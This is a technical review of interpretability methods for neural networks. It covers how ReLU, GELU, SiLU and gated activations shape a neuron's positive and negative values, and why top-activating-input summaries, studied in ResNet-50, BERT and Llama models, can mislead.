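Fang and Serra's formulation for optimisation software includes the negative part of each pre-activation z as an explicit variable, equal to max(0, −z). The pre-activation is the post-activation minus this variable. The network has no neuron for the variable, but the software needs it because it searches over inputs, and a neuron that is off for one input may be on for another.

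*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting the problem into cases. Tighter bounds can make many of the cases unnecessary. The method of Zhou and colleagues, which is part of this tool, reduced the number of cases by up to 96 per cent.

Stable neurons can be rare over the full range of possible inputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) computed the highest and lowest pre-activations over all possible inputs for small classifiers of handwritten digits, then removed inactive neurons and merged redundant active ones without changing the output. The networks below had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the penalty is on the size of the weights during training.

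| Penalty | Accuracy | Removed from layer 1 | Removed from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 |

Without the penalty, the researchers found no neuron to remove, so a neuron that outputs zero for every picture in a dataset may still activate for some other input.

A proof may nevertheless depend on very few neurons. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) describes a solver that tries combinations of on and off states, then discards the states that a contradiction doesn't need. In the paper's three-neuron example, one neuron being off was enough to rule out a violation, whatever the states of the other two, but a top-k list would leave that neuron out.

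### Minima from maxima

Although ReLU takes a maximum, a network can also compute minima by using negative weights:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the second term subtracts the excess and leaves b. Otherwise the term is zero and leaves a. The minimum is high only when both a and b are high, so it is useful for detecting combinations.

If a is never negative, one neuron can pass it on with an outgoing weight of 1, and another can compute ReLU(a − b) with an outgoing weight of −1. For a = 6 and b = 1, the neurons have values 6 and 5, and the output is 1. A top-1 summary gives 6. The second neuron is most active when a is high and b is low, so its top-activating inputs are those where it lowers the output most. They show what the neuron responds to, but a reader who doesn't know the sign of its outgoing weight could mistake them for inputs that the network scores highly.

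If a can be negative, two neurons can represent it as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (Huybrechs, 2025) combines minima and maxima of this kind into a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. The network has 112 billion parameters, of which 15.4 million are nonzero.

The negative weight is unavoidable. *Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) proves that a ReLU network whose weights after the first layer are zero or more can compute only convex functions, provided any direct connections from the input are linear. A convex function's value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. A minimum breaks this rule, since min(t, −t) is −1 at t = −1 and t = 1, but 0 halfway between them.

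Every function a ReLU network can compute is a sum of maxima with plus or minus signs, so maxima are enough if negative weights are allowed. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) builds on this earlier result to prove that two hidden layers always suffice. The layers may have to be very wide. In the explicit construction of *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026), the bound on the second layer's width grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs to the maximum.

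*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies a related idea to trained networks. It splits a network into two streams that have no negative weights and subtracts the second stream's output from the first's.

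## Where to read the value, and which activation functions keep negative ones

Before ReLU, a neuron's lowest value comes from the input that suppresses it most, but after ReLU, the lowest value is usually a zero that many inputs share. Most language models with publicly downloadable weights don't use plain ReLU, and their neurons can pass strongly negative values to the next layer, so a list of a neuron's highest values can miss some of its largest effects.

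### Batch normalisation and the residual stream

Many image classifiers apply batch normalisation between the weighted sum and ReLU. This step subtracts the neuron's mean over the training data, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a neuron's weighted sums have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, then with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, a weighted sum of 10 becomes (10 − 20) / 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The negative value means the weighted sum is well below the neuron's average, not that the neuron's negative weights outweigh its positive ones.

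Negative values are common at this point. The survey *How important are activation functions in regression and classification?* (2022) notes that a neuron's inputs follow a normal distribution, especially after batch normalisation. If the learned shift is near zero, about half of them are negative.

Someone who recorded only the weighted sums might conclude that the neuron in the example never switches off. A learned scale of −1 would turn the weighted sum of 10 into 2 and reverse the order, so the inputs with the lowest sums would activate the neuron most. The safest number to record is the one that goes directly into ReLU, because ReLU applies its threshold of zero to that number.

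A transformer's residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its output. These numbers can be negative because no activation function follows the addition. A later layer can use a strongly negative number as easily as a strongly positive one, since its weights can have either sign, so the minimum of such a number over a dataset is as informative as its maximum.

A few numbers in the stream are large at every token, so a top-k list taken from the raw stream would probably contain the same few positions whatever the text. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured how far neighbouring layers cancel each other's contributions. Before comparing the layers, they set the five numbers with the largest mean absolute contribution to zero and subtracted each layer's mean.

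### How low each function goes

Leaky ReLU passes on positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α. *ANNZ+* (2024), which presents a tool for estimating galaxy redshifts, describes leaky ReLU as a remedy for neurons whose weights stop changing under ReLU. The slope below zero is α instead of zero, so these neurons still learn.

GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) is z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, point out that GELU weights an input by its value, whereas ReLU keeps or zeroes it based only on its sign. SiLU (sigmoid linear unit), also called Swish, replaces Φ(z) with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and has a similar shape.

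The table applies these functions to the five pre-activations that served to compare ReLU with tanh.

| Function | 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −2 | −6 | Lowest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.01 | 4 | 1 | −0.001 | −0.02 | −0.06 | No limit |
| GELU | 4.000 | 0.841 | −0.0460 | −0.0455 | almost 0 | −0.170, near z = −0.75 |
| SiLU | 3.928 | 0.731 | −0.0475 | −0.2384 | −0.0148 | −0.278, near z = −1.28 |

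*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the location of SiLU's minimum. GELU's minimum can be located from its derivative, which *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives as Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. At z = −0.75, the derivative is 0.227 − 0.226, or almost zero, so the minimum is close to that point.

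Leaky ReLU keeps all five neurons in order, but with α = 0.01 a pre-activation of −400 has only as much effect as one of 4. GELU and SiLU don't keep the order. After SiLU, the neuron at −2 has the lowest value, while the one at −6 is close to zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that SiLU is negative for every negative input but returns towards zero as the input becomes very negative. GELU gives nearly the same output for −0.1 and −2.

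For a neuron with GELU or SiLU, inputs that suppress it moderately therefore produce the lowest post-activations. The inputs that suppress it most produce values near zero, as do many others, so a researcher has to sort by pre-activation to find them.

### Gated neurons

In most recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them after applying an activation function to one. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines several such designs. If g is the sum that goes through the activation function (the gate) and u is the other sum, their values are

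ReGLU: max(0, g) × u

GeGLU: GELU(g) × u

SwiGLU: SiLU(g) × u

Because u can be any number, all three are unbounded in both directions. The table gives some examples for SwiGLU.

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1.28 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.56 |
| −1.28 | −20 | −0.28 | 5.57 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

No later step removes the −5.72. With an outgoing weight of 0.5, it adds −2.86 to the residual stream, which is equal in size and opposite in sign to what the 5.72 in the first row adds. A top-k list ordered from highest value to lowest would put the neuron with 5.72 first and the one with −5.72 last.

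The sign of a gated neuron's value is also a convention. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of u's weights and of the outgoing weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The reversal swaps the neuron's highest and lowest values, as the corresponding change does for tanh. This is also true of ReGLU, so the argument for preferring the positive end doesn't hold there, although ReGLU has exact zeros and a neuron at zero still contributes nothing.

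"The neuron's activation" can now refer to g, SiLU(g), u or the product. *Soft Reasoning* (2025), which compares ways of sampling answers from a Llama model, counts a neuron as active if SiLU(g) is above zero. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the product, which is the number that the outgoing weights multiply. By the first rule, the neuron with g = 3 and u = −2 is active and the neuron with g = −1.28 and u = −20 is not, although their products are almost the same size.

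The product measures what a neuron contributes better than g alone, which gives neither the sign nor the size of the contribution. But a product of 5.7 can come from a positive g and a positive u, or from a slightly negative g and a very negative u, and these two cases may correspond to unrelated kinds of text. A summary of a gated neuron is easier to interpret if it lists g and u next to each product.

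### Which functions language models use

SwiGLU is the usual choice. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) confirms from Qwen 3's technical report that Qwen 3 does. All 12 of Gerstner and Schütze's models are gated, and ten use SwiGLU while the two from the Gemma family use GeGLU.

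| Function | Examples | Exact zeros | Strongly negative values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | OPT | Yes | No |
| Squared ReLU | Nemotron-H | Yes | No |
| GELU without a gate | GPT-2, Pythia | No | No |
| ReGLU | Versions of Llama 2 converted to ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| GeGLU | Gemma 2, T5-v1.1 | No | Yes |
| SwiGLU | Llama 3, Qwen 3, Mistral, OLMo, DeepSeek-V2, Kimi K2 | No | Yes |

The ReLU argument applies fully to OPT and Nemotron-H. It is a fair approximation for a single neuron in GPT-2 or Pythia, whose value never falls below −0.17. It does not hold, even approximately, for the models in the last row.

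### Strongly negative values

A neuron's strongly negative values might not mean anything to a reader, so several groups have looked at the inputs that cause them. In the largest survey, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model on a million chat conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web text, and recorded the product for each neuron. Because the product can be positive or negative, they collected the text excerpts that produced the most positive values separately from those that produced the most negative, and had a language model write descriptions for each set.

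For one neuron, the most negative excerpts mentioned Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. The most positive ones included references to the eastern Sierra and the east coast. Someone who saw only the positive excerpts might describe the neuron as responding to "east" and miss its response to the west coast. Choi and colleagues report that a neuron's positive and negative sides are often related, but don't say for how many neurons.

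Gerstner and Schütze studied six neurons of OLMo-7B in more detail, using 20 million tokens of the model's training text. Each neuron strongly affects the probability of a particular word and its variants.

| Word | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| review | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| well | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| again | 5.12 | −3.48 |
| these | 12.79 | −2.18 |
| when | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| there | 14.41 | −2.31 |

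In five of the six neurons, the highest value is farther from zero than the lowest, and Gerstner and Schütze found that the side that reaches farther from zero is often also easier to interpret. In the sixth, the neuron for "when", the lowest value is farther from zero. Its outgoing weights point away from "when", so a negative value makes that word more likely. Its value reaches −6.14 after the word "at" in a passage that continues with "as soon as". Its top-activating inputs show only the weaker effect, which is to make "when" less likely.

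These six neurons may not be typical, because Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons from the last layers that they expected to be interpretable. They acknowledge that this could be called cherry-picking. Still, their weight measurements suggest that negative values are not limited to a few neurons. In most neurons of the 12 models, the weights for g and u are close to orthogonal, so a positive gate does not by itself make u positive.

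The sign can also help to change a model's behaviour. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) selects neurons whose mean value is positive when the model reasons correctly and negative when it doesn't, or the reverse. It reports that these neurons distinguish the two cases particularly well. A top-k list would include such a neuron in one case and omit it in the other, without showing that its effect had reversed.

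### Small negative values from closed gates

A gate is closed when g is zero or less. With ReGLU, the neuron then contributes nothing, but with SwiGLU or GeGLU it still passes on a small multiple of u with the sign reversed. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) notes that a gated neuron's response to its inputs depends on the gate's value, which is negative on average if the gate is usually closed. With SwiGLU, for example, raising u from 1 to 2 lowers the product from −0.28 to −0.56 at g = −1.28, but raises it from 2.86 to 5.72 at g = 3.

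Researchers disagree on how much attention to give closed gates. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) chose to analyse the gate's weights partly because the gate's activation is "mostly positive". However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62 to 83 per cent of gates were closed at a given token in the ten gated models they examined. Both can be true if "mostly positive" refers to the size of the activations rather than how often they are positive, since SiLU's output has no upper limit but never falls below −0.28.

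Gerstner and Schütze found that the neuron for "again" can affect the prediction even when its gate is closed. After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate is slightly negative and u is positive, so their product is negative. The neuron's outgoing weights point away from "again", so the negative product makes "again" more likely. Replacing SiLU with ReLU would remove this effect, because the gate would be zero.

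*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* ablates only the negative gate pre-activations, setting them to zero, in the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations deviate most from a bell curve. Two benchmarks of paired sentences that differ slightly, BLiMP and TSE, then measure how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

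| Neurons with negative pre-activations set to zero | BLiMP | TSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| The selected 1% | 77.5% | 55.2% |
| A random 1% | 81.1% | 84.1% |
| The 40% closest to a bell curve | 81.5% | 85.9% |

The last row is a control, because that ablation harms the model's general ability to predict text about as much as ablating the selected neurons does. It leaves grammar intact but lowers scores on tests of science, reading and common sense by about 11 points on average, compared with 4 points for the selected neurons. Mistral 7B gave a similar result on grammar, but the effect was much weaker in Qwen3 8B, where TSE fell only from 84.8 to 78.6 per cent.

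A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model with GELU, separates inputs that are otherwise similar, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten pairs that it separated most, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower. GELU brings the lower one close to zero and leaves the other noticeably negative, so the next layer still receives different values. A list of the neuron's top-activating inputs would contain neither input from these pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most separated pairs more often had one positive and one negative value, so this mechanism seems less common there.

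Closed gates can also matter as a group, even when each contributes little. Suppose a neuron's outgoing weights point in the same direction as its weights for u. If u is 1 and the gate is at −1.28, the neuron adds −0.28 in that direction, partly cancelling what was there. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the combined effect of many such neurons by running a layer's neurons with and without the previous layer's contribution in their input. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons removed about half of that contribution (0.497). Setting the outputs of closed gates to zero reduced this fraction to −0.032, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B it reduced the fraction from 0.336 to −0.010.

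They also trained small models from scratch without these negative outputs. These models needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the prediction error that ordinary SwiGLU models reached after 5.7 billion, which suggests that the negative outputs are somewhat useful. The experiment used only one model size and one training recipe, so it is weak evidence about large models.

Large positive gate values still matter. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) found that suppressing the largest positive gate outputs harmed trained SwiGLU models at both sizes it tested. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, zeroing the selected neurons' positive values did more damage than zeroing their negative values, and reversing the sign of the negative outputs did more damage still. Reversing them in 2 per cent of neurons raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text,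 from 6.5 to 2,277. The reversal left every magnitude unchanged, so a summary that records only magnitudes would lose the sign information that the model depended on.

### What to keep

For a gated neuron, ranking by magnitude finds the large effects in both directions if the list also shows the sign. An ungated GELU or SiLU neuron needs post-activations for the highest values and pre-activations for the lowest. The table gives a default for each activation function and for the residual stream.

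| Function or reading point | Inputs to show for one neuron | Neurons to list for one input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, squared ReLU | Maximum only, unless the neuron never switches off | Maximum only |
| Leaky ReLU | Both ends | Largest magnitudes after the function, with signs |
| GELU or SiLU without a gate | Both ends, with the low end read before the function | Maximum only, as an approximation |
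| ReGLU, GeGLU, SwiGLU | Both ends of the product | Largest magnitudes of the product, with signs |
| Residual stream | Both ends | Largest magnitudes after subtracting each position's mean, with signs |

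## How much of a neuron its top-activating inputs explain

In the ReLU image classifier ResNet-50, the 100 photographs that activate a channel most account for about 1.5 per cent of the channel's effect on the network's predictions for 50,000 photographs. On average, each of the 100 accounts for about 7.6 times as much of the effect as a typical photograph, but together they make up only 0.2 per cent of the photographs. The others often activate the channel for different reasons, which makes a description based on the top 100 less useful.

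### Finding the highest values

Methods that rank a dataset's inputs by a neuron's value usually use only the top few. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that MILAN, which trains a small network to write descriptions, uses 15 images per neuron, and that CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, uses 100. Ranking gives a list of top inputs even for a neuron that never responds, so the list should include the neuron's values. In the second-to-last layers of two vision transformers (transformers that process images), 5 and 7 per cent of neurons never reached 0.01 on the whole dataset. In the same layer of a third, every neuron reached 0.01 at least once.

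Erhan's method of computing an input instead is called activation maximisation. As Feucht and Bau write it, the aim is to find

x* = the input of length ρ that gives the neuron its highest value

Without a fixed length there may be no maximum. For a first-layer neuron with weights 3 and 4 and no bias, doubling an input that activates it doubles its value. Among inputs of length 1, the best is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 5 and is simply the neuron's weights divided by 5. Deeper neurons have no such shortcut, so each step moves the input along the gradient:

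new x = x + step size × gradient of the neuron's value

With ReLU, gradient ascent on the input can stop well short of the maximum activation. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) gives the example of a function that applies ReLU to every pixel and adds up the results, where pixels range from −1 (black) to 1 (white). A white image gives the highest value. But a pixel that starts below zero has zero gradient and never changes, so the final image depends on the starting one.

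They then computed images for the class neurons of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using the gradients of leaky ReLU but the values of the original network. After 500 steps, the average value was about 330, compared with 300 for ordinary gradients, so the images from ordinary gradients weren't the best possible ones.

A single image for a neuron's maximum activation also omits the rest of its range. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, call such images insufficient and sometimes misleading. They compute a series of images between the lowest and highest observed values, but for combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. In the first layer of one image classifier, a series changes from dark–light edges to light–dark edges, which an image for only one end wouldn't show.

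Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use a threshold. For each channel, they find the value that its map exceeds at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all pictures. They enlarge each map to the size of its picture, mark the pixels above the threshold, and compare the marked area with the areas that human annotators labelled for 1,197 visual concepts. The score is the intersection over union:

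IoU = pixels that are marked and show the concept / pixels that are marked or show the concept

If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 and the two areas share 500, the IoU is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. A channel counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if their IoU is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two areas of equal size reach 0.04 when only 8 per cent of each overlaps the other.

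Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image patches that most activated each AlexNet unit and asked them to judge the unit's label. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 per cent in the first. For labels written by other people, the figures were 91 and 82 per cent. The patches and the labels both came from the top of each unit's activation range, so the test doesn't show whether the labels fit inputs that activate the unit less strongly.

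### Top Impact

To measure how much the highest values matter, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and ran the ImageNet validation photographs through the network. They define the channel's impact on one photograph as

impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

Both changes compare the intact network with the ablated one. For a given photograph, the change in accuracy is 1 if the network is right only with the channel, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. This value is then divided by the number of photographs that the intact network gets right. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the change in loss is divided by the total loss over all photographs. A positive impact means that the channel helps.

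Suppose the network classifies 40,000 photographs correctly and has a total loss of 50,000. A channel that lowers the loss on one photograph by 0.5 has an impact of 0.000005 if the network's answer stays the same, but 0.0000175 if the channel also makes the answer correct. A photograph that the network can barely classify may therefore count heavily even if the channel's value for it is modest.

Top Impact is the share of total impact that comes from the fraction β of photographs with the highest values:

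TI(β) = sum of |impact| over the top β of photographs / sum of |impact| over all photographs

The channel's mean over all positions determines the order of the photographs, and harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. If every photograph had equal impact, TI(β) would equal β. The last column below is the share of impact divided by the share of photographs.

| Photographs | Share of photographs | Share of impact | Times an even share |
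|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top tenth | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top half | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |
| Bottom half | 50% | 22.54% | 0.5 |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a neuron's highest activations are not enough to explain it. The figures support this, but the shares in the first two rows are tiny mostly because those rows cover so few photographs. If the dataset had ten times as many photographs, the top 100 would account for roughly a tenth as much, although the network would be the same. The rows for the top tenth and the two halves are a better guide because they don't depend on dataset size in this way.

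The bottom half's share is perhaps more surprising. Photographs in which a channel is already at zero everywhere have no impact, so the bottom half must include some that activate it at least somewhat.

The highest values also matter more in later layers. The table shows their share of impact from the first convolution to the last block of layers.

| Photographs | Conv 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
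|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.319% | 0.454% | 0.574% | 1.369% | 2.007% |
| Top tenth | 12.42% | 14.80% | 16.53% | 28.28% | 39.38% |
| Top half | 55.23% | 59.49% | 62.08% | 76.85% | 84.55% |

In the first convolution, one of the top 100 photographs matters only 1.6 times as much as an average photograph, compared with 10 times as much in the last block. This makes sense if early channels respond to edges and colours, which nearly every photograph contains.

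Using zero as the replacement value may also contribute. For a channel that never switches off, like neuron 1 in the first section's table, replacing values with zero changes the highest ones most, but replacing them with the mean may change the lowest ones more. Top Impact might look quite different for such channels if the mean were used instead.

### What the lower values respond to

A neuron's top-activating photographs may not show what it responds to at lower values. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block into eight equal steps from zero to the maximum and counted which classes occurred in each. The highest steps contain snow and skiing, while lower ones contain dog-like animals. Descriptions based on the top photographs mention only the snow, although far fewer photographs fall into the highest steps. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout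 its range, but to different kinds at different values, so a description based on its top photographs would be too narrow.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection from single concepts to logical combinations such as "cat or dog". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) builds on this by describing each part of a neuron's activation range separately. It sorts a channel's non-zero activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm, then searches for the combination of three concepts that best matches each range.

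In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, one channel responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that about 85 per cent responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had earlier found 31 per cent, considering only the highest activations. Both figures depend on which concepts the inspectors counted as related.

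Some activation ranges have no specific meaning. For these, the search returns combinations of colours such as "black or blue or grey", as it does for untrained networks. The table gives the percentage of channels that get such a label in each range, for a layer with ReLU and for a layer without ReLU in another network, DenseNet-161.

| Layer | Lowest range | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest range |
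|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In both layers, the values near zero are the least specific. These are the lowest values in the layer with ReLU, but they are in the middle of the range in the layer without it, where the lowest values are as specific as the highest. The two networks differ in more than ReLU, but the result supports showing both ends of the range for any layer that keeps its negative values.

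La Rosa and colleagues also masked each range and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6 and 13.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that the network uses the full range of activations. But masking only the top 0.5 per cent of values changed 12.9 per cent of predictions, as many as masking the second range. The second range probably contains many more values. If so, a single high value has more effect than a single low one, which agrees with the Top Impact results.

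### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a formula that predicts its value for any input:

predicted value = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the picture shows the concept. It comes either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. With made-up weights, neuron 136 might be described as 3 × skiing + 1 × dog, which predicts an activation of 3 for a ski slope and 1 for a dog. This single description covers both roles and gives their relative strength.

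The method first fits weights for thousands of concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. It then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when the correlation between predicted and actual values improves by less than 0.02. For ResNet-50's last block, descriptions average between four and five concepts. The table gives average scores for that block on photographs not used for fitting.

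| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The ablation score measures how well the predicted values can replace the real ones in the network. It is 1 if the loss doesn't change for any photograph and 0 if the predictions do no better than the channel's mean. The best method scores 0.073, so the predictions from its descriptions disturb the loss only about 7 per cent less than the mean does. Its correlation of 0.38 is also modest, since the predictions explain only about 14 per cent of the variance of a channel with that correlation.

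Part of the method's lead comes from the scoring, which uses another SigLIP model to predict values from the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng scored with a model from a different family, the best correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 0.19 to 0.17. The weighted sum still came first, but it also had the advantage of using several concepts, while CLIP-Dissect used one.

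A more basic limit is that the method fits values after ReLU, which are zero for all suppressed inputs. If cats suppress a neuron that responds only to snow, and cats and snow never appear together, no fit to these values can reveal the suppression. The search also considers the remaining concepts with the highest weights first, so the description would rarely include a concept that lowers the neuron's value. To find such concepts, a researcher would have to fit the pre-activations and allow strongly negative weights.

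### One neuron on several datasets

A neuron's top-activating inputs also depend on the dataset. In a dataset of photographs without snow, neuron 136 would probably activate most on dogs, and someone who saw only the top photographs would call it a dog detector.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron in a language model can seem to have a clear but different meaning depending on which dataset its top-activating sentences come from. For neuron 221 in BERT's final layer, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website ask what songs mean. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages begin with dates and describe historical events, and those from novels describe people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

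Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists of top-activating sentences, compared with 4 of 29 random lists. However, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the two ranges overlapped 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so the two lists came from different parts of the neuron's activation range.

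"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two main reasons for the illusion, besides the annotators' tendency to see patterns. Each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers. The ten sentences at an extreme of a neuron's activation therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the neuron encodes what they share. Annotators found patterns as often for random combinations of neurons (27 of 33 lists) as for single neurons.

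This may be less of a problem for ReLU neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of them, the number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80 per cent. A likely reason for the difference is that AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, whereas the BERT values can be negative and don't pass through an activation function of their own. Oikarinen and Weng found a similar contrast in the last block of one vision transformer, where their descriptions reached a correlation of 0.35 for neurons after the activation function but only 0.15 for values in the residual stream.

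Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead draws its top examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller text collections, and reports that each list contains text from at least two of them. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. A mixed dataset also wouldn't have helped with neuron 136, since snow would still fill the top of the list and hide the dogs.

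### Testing descriptions on the full range

Many studies test a description of a neuron by showing people its top-activating inputs and asking whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this test cannot detect when a description is too broad. In their example, a dataset has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates only for the three pets.

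| Description | Activating inputs that fit it | Fitting inputs that activate the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The usual test measures only the first column, where "pet" and "animal" tie because descriptions aren't penalised for being too broad. The second column doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". A measure has to penalise both errors, as IoU does.

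Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. They took correct descriptions and added false labels at random until each description applied to twice as many inputs, which should lower the score. The correlation over all inputs fell for more than 99 per cent of neurons, while the score based only on top inputs never fell. A popular compromise, which calculates the correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs, detected the change for only 60 per cent. It often fails because most concepts are rare. If one picture in 1,000 shows the concept, only about one in 1,000 gets a false label, and a sample of 25 random pictures will usually contain no falsely labelled ones.

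Labelling every picture would solve this, but it costs about $600 per description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost to $0.72. They also show raters more pictures with high values, but then reduce each picture's weight in proportion to how much more likely it was to be chosen. This correction makes the result an estimate for the whole dataset, unlike the result from a plain mixture of top and random inputs.

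They tested 100 neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, limiting the weighted sum to a single concept. The table gives the average correlation between the neurons' values and the human ratings.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 |
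| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The first method is the only one that fits the whole range of activations, and it ranked first for both networks even without extra concepts. Its lead on ResNet-50 is small, given standard errors of about 0.01. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models to write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these descriptions often fit the top images too closely to describe lower activations, and that their quality varies more from neuron to neuron.

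Rater errors probably lower all the scores. Raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so if 10 of 1,000 pictures show a concept, a single rater would wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990 as showing it.

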